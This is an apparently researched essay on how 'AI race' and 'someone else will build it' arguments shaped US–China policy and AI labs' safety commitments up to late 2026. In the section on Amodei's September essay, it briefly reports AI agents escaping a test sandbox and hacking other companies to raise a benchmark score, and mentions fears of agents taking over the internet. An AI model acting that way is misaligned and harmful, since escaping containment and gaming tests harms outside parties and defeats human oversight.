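An earlier CSET study, *Mainframes*, looked at about 4,000 articles from three outlets. Its definition of competition included rivalry between companies and a "battle for talent", so a story about two American firms hiring each other's engineers could qualify. The share of AI articles with a competition theme peaked in 2015, two years before China published its national AI plan. Most writers used the theme to explain events. The Americans who used it to call for action came mainly from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

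Both counts end before ChatGPT's release, and neither can show whether talk of a race changed any official's mind. But they suggest that the people calling for action were often in a position to get it.

### From lobbying to policy

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing to China to 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors.

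In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. The people behind those controls included former CSET staff, one of whom had also worked for the commission. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and companies that had lobbied for the increase won large contracts.

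Other companies cited China when they opposed regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". California's governor vetoed the bill, but the website isn't evidence of his reasons. The following year, when the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

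Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the paper is not independent support for his argument. The article lists CSET among the groups that shaped the Biden administration's thinking, and discloses that Transformer's main funder also gave money to CSET. The article's dates and quotations make a good case that companies promoted the race and often got what they asked for, but they don't establish that officials would have refused if the companies hadn't promoted it.

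In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race". According to Scott's *Beyond the Space Race*, it contained over 90 federal actions. The plan began by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI, and it called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of data centres and more military purchases.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who wanted the military to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Vice President Vance feared that pausing for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Hegseth is openly trading caution for speed, as a Moloch-style argument would predict, but he may have wanted speed even without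 a race.

### One race, opposite policies

The Biden and Trump administrations both believed they were in a race with China but drew nearly opposite conclusions from it. Biden's officials told reporters that they had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead. They limited chip sales, but also required AI companies to report on safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a farewell address in which Biden called for safeguards while insisting that America, not China, must lead.

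Trump revoked the safety reporting rules on his first day in office and later let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under conditions. His adviser David Sacks defined winning the race as having the world run on American technology. By that definition, selling chips is a way to win. Nvidia agreed with him, while Anthropic wanted tighter controls to stop China from building powerful AI first.

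If the same belief can justify both selling chips to China and refusing to, the belief alone doesn't explain either policy. Officials' views about AGI probably mattered. Several Biden officials thought AGI was close and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance, so they had a reason to keep chips from China. A senior Trump adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Money may have mattered too. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the loosening of export controls partly to American technology businesses that could no longer increase their profits under them.

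Some of the talk was justification after the fact. Sacks said that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, proved Trump right to revoke Biden's order. But DeepSeek released R1 on the same day that Trump revoked the order, so the model can hardly have been the reason.

The argument also fails sometimes. In 2025 the industry wanted Congress to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years, and one trade group called this important in the race against China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

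### What China has planned

China's intentions about superintelligence can't be observed by satellite, as Soviet missiles could, so its published plans are the best available evidence. The AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national strategy for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The government aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls only for exploring "development paths" for general AI. In the state newspaper *People's Daily*, the country's main planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

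The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI on the American model would probably require. This is better evidence than the plans, because a government can more easily leave its real aims out of a document than hide a huge data centre. It isn't conclusive, though, since the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing a treaty against such weapons.

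China is certainly interested in AI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said they want to build AGI, although Zhipu has raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites a trillion-yuan investment programme from Bank of China and a report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

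There is less evidence of how Chinese officials regard American talk of a race. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. An unnamed Chinese participant there said that the plan, with its opening line about dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but if it is typical, talk of a race weakens the people in China whom Americans would need to reach an agreement.

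Beijing's official complaints are easier to find, but they tend to be about what Americans do. In spring 2026, Beijing protested sharply when American regulators tightened the rules for electronics-testing laboratories in China (Zhang, 2026). In 2025, it summoned Nvidia over a suspected hidden capability in the company's chips. Nvidia denied that the capability existed, and UTS (2025) expected China to then push harder for self-sufficiency.

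### Has the prophecy come true?

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, points out that Chinese leaders can also hear American companies telling Washington that the loser in AI will be permanently subjugated. A Chinese leader who believed them would have to catch up or find a way to stop everyone. Werner notes that after the United States restricted China's access to chips, China limited exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry.

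These were responses to export controls, so talk of a race could have caused them only by first bringing about the controls, and officials had other reasons for imposing those. The fund was also China's third in a decade, so some of the money might have come anyway.

Critics of race talk argue both that China is not racing to superintelligence and that American talk creates the race it describes. Yet after nearly a decade of this talk, their own best evidence is that China still hasn't committed itself to the race. The two arguments are consistent only if the talk has not yet caused the race they predict. Rendall and colleagues say roughly this, warning that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

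The case is stronger for chips than for superintelligence. Phenomenal World argues that American chip controls are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. But DeepSeek's chief executive has complained that his company's problem was never money but the ban on advanced chips, according to IT Brief UK. Both may be right, since a company that can't buy enough chips has a strong reason to use those it has more efficiently.

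### What would have happened without the talk?

American politicians might well have gone easy on AI companies even without talk of a race with China, because they compete for jobs and investment with or without a foreign rival. Harvard Law School's *Move Fast, Break Things* (2026) notes that American states were offering technology firms tax breaks, subsidies and deregulation well before the present rivalry, each hoping to become the next Silicon Valley.

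The Pentagon would probably have bought AI without talk of a race with China, because AI is useful for analysing intelligence and steering drones against any opponent. In a review of writing on the "AI cold war", He and Heeks found that the framing comes largely from officials and policy commentators who think AI is vital to national security. If so, the belief in AI's military value came before much of the talk. They also report critics' view that the framing exaggerates China's abilities and helps technology firms and defence contractors, so the talk may still have increased the budget.

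Export controls are harder to imagine without talk of an unavoidable race, since they are aimed at China. But an official who thought China would reach superintelligence whatever America did would have little reason to restrict its access to chips. The controls rest on the belief that the United States can slow China down, which is close to the opposite of claiming that China's progress is inevitable.

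Better models have also changed policy, sometimes towards caution. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but gave it to only a few trusted partners because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the head of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with Wall Street's chief executives, and the administration began work on an order about AI and cybersecurity (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

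### Twelve days in May

That order is the best place to look for a decision that the China argument changed. Under the draft, companies could choose to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. The drafters expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the draft.

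Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it began, when some guests were already flying in. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, telephoned the president that morning and, in one official's words, "derailed it". He reportedly raised the fear that voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American companies down and give China the lead. Elon Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies build competing models, made similar calls. Trump then told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

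The president gave the China argument as his reason on the day he made the decision, after hearing it from someone who wanted that result. Few other decisions are this well documented. But other reasons may have contributed. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation", and Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reported that several chief executives could not attend the signing. Sacks's worry about licensing would have been a reason to object even if China had no AI industry.

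On 2 June Trump signed the order without a ceremony. The text was nearly identical to the leaked draft (Pompilio 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). One change cut the government's time with a model from 90 days to 30 (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

America's lead over China cannot have changed much in 12 days. If Trump had thought that the testing scheme endangered it, he should have refused to sign the second time too, unless the shorter testing period satisfied him. At most, then, the China argument explains a 12-day delay and 60 fewer days of voluntary testing. Even the shorter period may have had another cause, since companies that wanted to release their models sooner would have asked for the same change.

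Trump also said only that America was ahead, not that China would race regardless of what America did. To show that the inevitability claim mattered, we would need something like a memo in which officials considered testing American models if China agreed to test its own, then rejected the idea because they were sure China never would. No such record has come to light. The public evidence shows that worry about China can help to delay a mild rule, but not that any government chose to race because it had given up hope that China would hold back.

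### If the rival is real

Those who defend talk of a race with China can answer that leaders who accurately describe a rival are not creating one. Mark Kennedy (2025), in *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World*, argues that China is feeding an AI-powered build-up by merging civilian and military technology, and that the United States was right to restrict chips in response. A Hoover Institution paper (2026) treats the superpower race as already under way and barely under control. If they are right, refusing to talk about the rivalry would leave the United States less prepared without making China any less capable.

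The critics concede much of this. Arbel and Tokson agree that an American lead is worth having, and they report Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its models. Werner thinks that giving up America's technological edge would be disastrous, and that raising the alarm would be reasonable if China were fully committed to AI while Washington lagged behind. But in 2024 Werner thought the evidence showed the opposite, with China about a year behind.

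This reply is a good defence of the claim that China is a strong rival with military ambitions, but a much weaker defence of the claim that China will race to superintelligence whatever the United States does. China's behaviour while the United States is speeding up can't show how it would respond to American restraint.

Even when the rival is real, speed is not necessarily the best protection. OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson infer that when a leader speeds up, its rivals often do too, because they learn from each success what is worth trying. They admit that some leads last, such as those in advanced chipmaking machines and stealth aircraft, where the knowledge is hard to copy. If they are right about AI models, a government worried about China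 has more to gain from guarding its companies' models against theft than from letting those companies skip safety tests.

A government that talks of a race with China can also negotiate with it. In spring 2026 Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. Within weeks the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

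## How do AI companies use the claim that someone else will build it?

AI companies point to competitors much as governments point to China. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and wrote that if AI was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, goes on to suggest a nonprofit through which the technology would belong to the world. OpenAI began later that year.

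Altman's reasoning is a case of the replaceability argument:

1. Someone will build the technology whether or not we do.
2. So our staying out would change little.
3. We would build it more safely than the others, or put it to better use.
4. So we should build it.

The first premise is weaker than fatalism because it concerns only what happens if *we* stop, not if everyone does. The third premise is incompatible with thorough fatalism because it assumes that who builds the technology affects the outcome.

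Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, uses similar reasoning to explain why it won't promise to stop development alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

### Glover's weapons scientist

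The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of argument in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). In one example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would otherwise do the job. Glover notes that the same defence would cover almost any crime, because somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer. But he thinks the argument is hard to refute for people who, like him, judge actions by their consequences.

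Part of Glover's answer is that a tiny effect is still an effect. In his story, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. A week later, the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager would notice one missing bean, and each bandit goes home feeling innocent, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm. He calls this the principle of divisibility. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), course notes on the paper, gives pollution as a typical case, and Steve's waste in Alexander's lake fits that description.

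The principle covers only harms that come in degrees. It doesn't cover outcomes like who wins an election, which a single vote may not affect at all. Whether anyone ever builds superintelligence is more like the election, because a company couldn't prevent it by abstaining if four others were certain to succeed. But how soon superintelligence arrives and how many tests its builders skip are matters of degree, so a company that brings the date forward by a month is responsible for that month.

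No company is certain to succeed, either. Suppose five companies each have an independent 50% chance of building superintelligence within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. If one company drops out, the chance falls only to 94%, and that company can fairly say it made little difference. But if the others drop out too, one by one, the chance falls to 88%, 75%, 50% and finally zero. The claim that someone else will build it is therefore nearly true for any one company while the others carry on, but it is false for the five as a group.

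Glover also considers the other effects of the weapons scientist's choice. A scientist who takes the job gives up the chance to do more useful work, and makes weapons research more respectable among colleagues who value the scientist's opinion. One who refuses on principle can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. These effects can build on themselves, in what Glover calls spirals, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. A few well-known AI researchers could start a spiral by refusing to build AI, and people known for worrying about AI could start one in the opposite direction by founding a company that builds it.

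None of this makes refusing right in every case. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job. Glover considers a stricter rule, which he names after the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that evil may come into the world but not through me. He is wary of it, because people who avoid doing wrong themselves may leave others to suffer the consequences. Anyone who thinks no decent person should work at an AI company has to answer this objection.

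### When one more competitor makes things worse

The replaceability argument is strongest when the company joining the race is more careful than its rivals. Suppose four companies are competing to build superintelligence, and whichever wins has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A fifth company enters that would have only a 10% chance of causing one if it won. If all five are equally likely to win, the overall risk falls from 20% to 18%.

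But a fifth competitor may make the other four hurry. If their risk rises to 23%, the overall risk is 20.4%, slightly higher than if the careful company had not entered. The benefit disappears once the others' risk reaches 22.5%. A founder therefore needs to judge both how rivals will react and how careful the new company will be, and the first is probably harder.

The entrepreneur Luke Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that choices like these sped up the whole field. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. Donors who expected no return promised OpenAI a billion dollars. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, which most of its own staff did not expect to succeed, and the investment boom followed. Drago thinks these decisions brought general AI decades closer, and points out that experts' forecasts of how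 long it will take have shrunk tenfold since 2020. The forecasts show that progress surprised the experts, but not how much of the surprise was due to OpenAI. Still, OpenAI was founded so that Google wouldn't be first, and it seems to have given Google and everyone else more reason to rush.

The argument is also less convincing when researchers apply it to themselves, because companies pay some of them far more than they would pay someone they could easily replace. Drago reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and had to raise the offer to about $1.5 billion before he accepted.

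Every founder can believe the third premise, but the companies can't all be safer than average. The premise is also hard to reconcile with a belief in the trap. If competition forces developers to give up whatever slows them down, it will put the same pressure on a careful newcomer. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and by the time Drago wrote in 2025 it was the most valuable private company in the world. This change doesn't prove that OpenAI abandoned its aims, but anyone who founds a company to resist the pressures of a race should expect to face those pressures too.

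### "The future of AI is already written"

Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all human work, uses a version of the argument that doesn't rely on being more careful than its rivals. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that critics on social media attacked its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu when he announced the company in April 2025. That October, *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compared humanity to a stream running down into a valley. It argued that AI will fully replace human labour whatever people decide, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten this "or to wait for others to initiate it in our absence".

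Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. They also quote Robert Merton, who studied both repeated discoveries and self-fulfilling prophecies. Merton thought that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed special explanation. As a more recent example, Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

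This is good evidence that a technology seldom depends on one inventor. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But in every pair, both inventors were trying to succeed and nobody was trying to stop them. The examples therefore support the claim that one person's refusal changes little, but they provide almost no evidence about what happens when many people refuse or when governments forbid the work. They also leave out technologies that people could have developed but didn't. For example, Drago mentions that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never built carts.

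Barnett and colleagues discuss two cases of restraint. They say that countries could limit nuclear power because they could use coal and gas instead, and that human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage. They expect attempts to prevent a technology to fail when it brings a quick and overwhelming advantage, and they cite nuclear weapons. The distinction is fair, and superintelligence, if people could control it, would bring that kind of advantage. But nuclear weapons are an awkward example, since several countries started work on them and then stopped. Drago complains that the theory can't be tested, because its defenders can always say that an abandoned technology must not have offered a decisive advantage. The defenders could answer this by saying in advance which technologies offer one.

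They also concede that bans and regulations can cause delay. keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts much of their determinism but thinks the route and speed still matter. keller argues that Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Speeding up automation gives people less time to prepare, so anyone who does it owes them a justification.

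The essay ends by inviting readers to "help accelerate the inevitable" and apply for a job. Drago takes this as a sign of bad faith, since nobody needs to work for an outcome that is bound to happen. But someone who thinks automation will be wonderful has good reason to want it sooner, just as a doctor might work to hasten a cure that others would eventually find. The case for joining Mechanize then depends on automation being wonderful, and the essay gives that claim only a couple of paragraphs. If full automation turned out to be a disaster, its inevitability would be no reason to bring it about sooner.

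### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Companies have also taken rivals' actions into account in their safety policies. When OpenAI announced an update to its policy on severe risks in April 2025, it said it might change its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this statement. The announcement attaches several conditions to it, which the policy sets out more fully.

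Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released such a system without comparable safeguards before it lowers its own. A forecast that a rival will do so is not enough. OpenAI must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, admit publicly that it has made the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back this up.

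These are real limits, but two are weaker than they look. If the rival has hardly any safeguards, OpenAI could stay ahead of it with very few. The condition about overall risk could also lead developers to repeat the bandits' mistake. Suppose ten developers each relax a safeguard, each adding 0.3 percentage points to the risk of a disaster. Each could say its own step was too small to be meaningful, but together they would add three points. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the conditions are met.

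### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide measures are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

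In an appendix, Anthropic makes some promises that depend on competitors. Its promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which it roughly defines as ones that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
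| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their protections, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out the case that worries people most, in which Anthropic is level with a careless rival, and Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case. The second promise will also be hard to trigger, because it applies only if every competitor is careful. If there were four competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four did would be 41%. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

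In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that called the strongest level of security against theft "currently not possible". But under the old policy, being unable to meet a requirement was a reason to pause, and competition explains why Anthropic no longer wanted to be bound by that rule. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive's remark to *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

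Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, a careful developer pausing while others went on without strong protections, "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI's clause applies only once a rival has acted, whereas Anthropic gave up its pledge because of a prediction. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make one if Anthropic can't. Any rivals that had been counting on Anthropic to stop now have less reason to hold back, though little has changed for those that never believed the pledge.

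### A licence to build, or a reason not to stop alone?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of AGI gives the technology a "veneer of inevitability", the impression that if one company doesn't build it, another will. It says this also gives governments an excuse to do nothing. AI Now doubts that present methods will lead to AGI, but its criticism doesn't depend on that, because a company could be right about where the technology is heading and still use the argument to justify what it already wanted to do. Tacheva, Appedu and Wright (2025), in *AI as "Unstoppable" and Other Inevitability Narratives in Tech*, studied over 1,200 pieces of online content and likewise concluded that people construct the idea of an unstoppable technology. However, showing where the idea comes from doesn't show that it is false.

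Defenders of conditional commitments reply that a promise to stop whatever others do would hand the lead to the least careful developer. In the earlier example of five companies, the careful company raised the overall risk from 20% to 20.4% by entering, so it should have stayed out. If it left now and the other four kept hurrying, the risk would rise to 23%, and the defenders would be right. If its departure let the others return to their original pace, the risk would fall back to 20%. The defence therefore depends on a guess about rivals that nobody outside those companies can easily check.

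A company that honestly believes it can't stop alone should welcome a rule that stops everyone. Anthropic says the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations would probably be for third parties to govern all the leading developers. Both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the draft American order on voluntary testing in May 2026, but this is only modest evidence of sincerity, because supporting voluntary tests commits a company to much less than accepting a binding limit would. Governments have less of an excuse, because a law can bind every developer in a country at once, so an official who says "someone else will build it" can only mean someone abroad.

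## What did the 2026 calls to slow AI development show?

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the world could not substantially slow AI development. In September he called for a slowdown, and the leaders of rival companies backed him within hours. This disproved any claim that competitors would never publicly support restraint. Claims that they will never accept binding limits, or that development will never slow, are harder to judge, because by early December no government had tried to limit the pace.

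### What changed Amodei's mind

The January essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", is subtitled *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI*. In it Amodei wrote that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company didn't build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on building it, and he couldn't see how anyone would persuade them to stop when nobody could enforce a deal. He called the temptation to build such a valuable technology "the trap".

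He wasn't a fatalist about the result, though. In the same essay he called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He also complained that people who expect AI systems to seize power mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. A critic could make the same complaint about his case against slowing down, which predicts what companies and countries will do from their incentives.

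He still thought democracies could deny chips to autocracies for a few years and use the lead to build AI more carefully. He also thought much stronger action might be justified if there were better evidence of an imminent, concrete danger.

By September, Amodei thought the danger had grown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was an accident at OpenAI. On 21 July, the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of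 agents could take over the entire internet.

He had seen little point in the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 because he thought the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Studying them then would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He thought current models were worth studying, and that an extra year or two to do so could greatly reduce the risk.

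In terms of the models of racing states, he had raised his estimate of the harm an uncontrolled system could do, and he had found a use for the time. Neither reason concerns what rivals would do, and the obstacle he described in January, that China might carry on regardless, remained. In November he still called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable".

So he reversed himself less fully than the two headlines suggest. Even so, if an official had dismissed a slowdown in the spring because the head of an AI company called it untenable, the official would have relied on a judgement that the company head largely abandoned within eight months.

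His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise forbid such agreements.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they are complying.

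Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Evaluators working inside the company can see whether it is cutting corners, but they don't slow it down. They would help a slowdown more later, once rivals had agreed to one, because rivals are more likely to keep an agreement if they can find out who is breaking it.

### Who else asked for a slowdown

Before September, Amodei had been asking for stricter rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he wanted the government to require tests for several risks, including loss of control and automated research.

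On 28 July a large group of people who work at AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, Amodei among them, by the count in SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. (Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the wording.)

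The signatories make a Moloch-style argument, identify the missing condition, and ask a particular government to help supply it. Their request is fairly modest. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary, so someone who thought the present pace was fine could have signed it.

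Sam Altman of OpenAI made similar comments. Axios reported that he called the July breach the first he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. He later said on a podcast that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

On 4 September, the lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together. Although they had just passed some of the country's strictest AI laws, they wrote in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

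Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September. Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, backed the general direction. Four companies that rarely agree had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Xi Jinping visited Washington less than two weeks later. The White House announced that the two countries would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents. Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to the news report *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that, by the White House's account, the two leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence"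 instead of artificial intelligence.

Such a channel could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, because each government could ask the other what had happened before assuming an attack. But it doesn't commit either government to slow AI development. Xi's remark about human control doesn't either, since a country could say the same thing while developing AI as fast as it liked.

A few days later, Trump told reporters why he had not wanted more: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He said the race would have a winner and a loser, with no second place.

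Trump said that America was winning. He didn't say that China would race whatever America did, which is the claim in Amodei's January essay and the excuse that critics of race talk usually expect. A leader who values winning that much has no use for a pact, even one that the other side would keep. If that was his real reason, persuading him that China would hold back would not have helped, and might have made him more confident of winning.

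It also means nobody tested the January claim about China. We can't tell whether Beijing would have accepted limits on development, because the American president says he didn't want any.

### Self-policing at home

On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check that the controls work, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber and colleagues point out that some of the companies were already doing some of this.

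The accord left open the possibility of making these steps law. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", but David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the problem as solved (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). That morning Trump had promised never to "stifle" the technology.

Congress passed nothing. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Republicans had followed Trump's lead and done little, but that Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January 2027, have joined calls for a bill. Trump could still veto a bill.

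### Amodei asks for a law

More than two dozen people spoke to Axios for a story summarised in Allen (2026), *AI employees sound alarm*. According to the story, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

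*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. He argued that only a legal requirement can make everyone comply, which is the standard argument for using law to escape a multipolar trap.

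The other companies spoke up within hours. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) summed up the companies' message as a plea to be stopped.

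Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry's biggest firms would write the rules to suit themselves. He argued that a company with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but that these costs would be unworkable for the many small custom models businesses are now building.

This is a good objection to a law that covers everyone, but legislators can exempt small firms, and some already have. Amodei's January essay mentions that the California and New York safety laws don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Such exemptions have a drawback, because small models that anyone can download and alter may be dangerous too.

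The objection also fits some parts of the plan much better than others. Audits cost a small firm proportionately more than a large one. But a compulsory wait before using a new frontier model would delay the leader most, because companies still catching up don't yet have such a model. That would be an odd rule for Amodei to propose if he wanted only to protect Anthropic's position.

### What was binding by December

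| Measure | Who has to comply | Does it limit the pace? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Neither country has to slow down | No |
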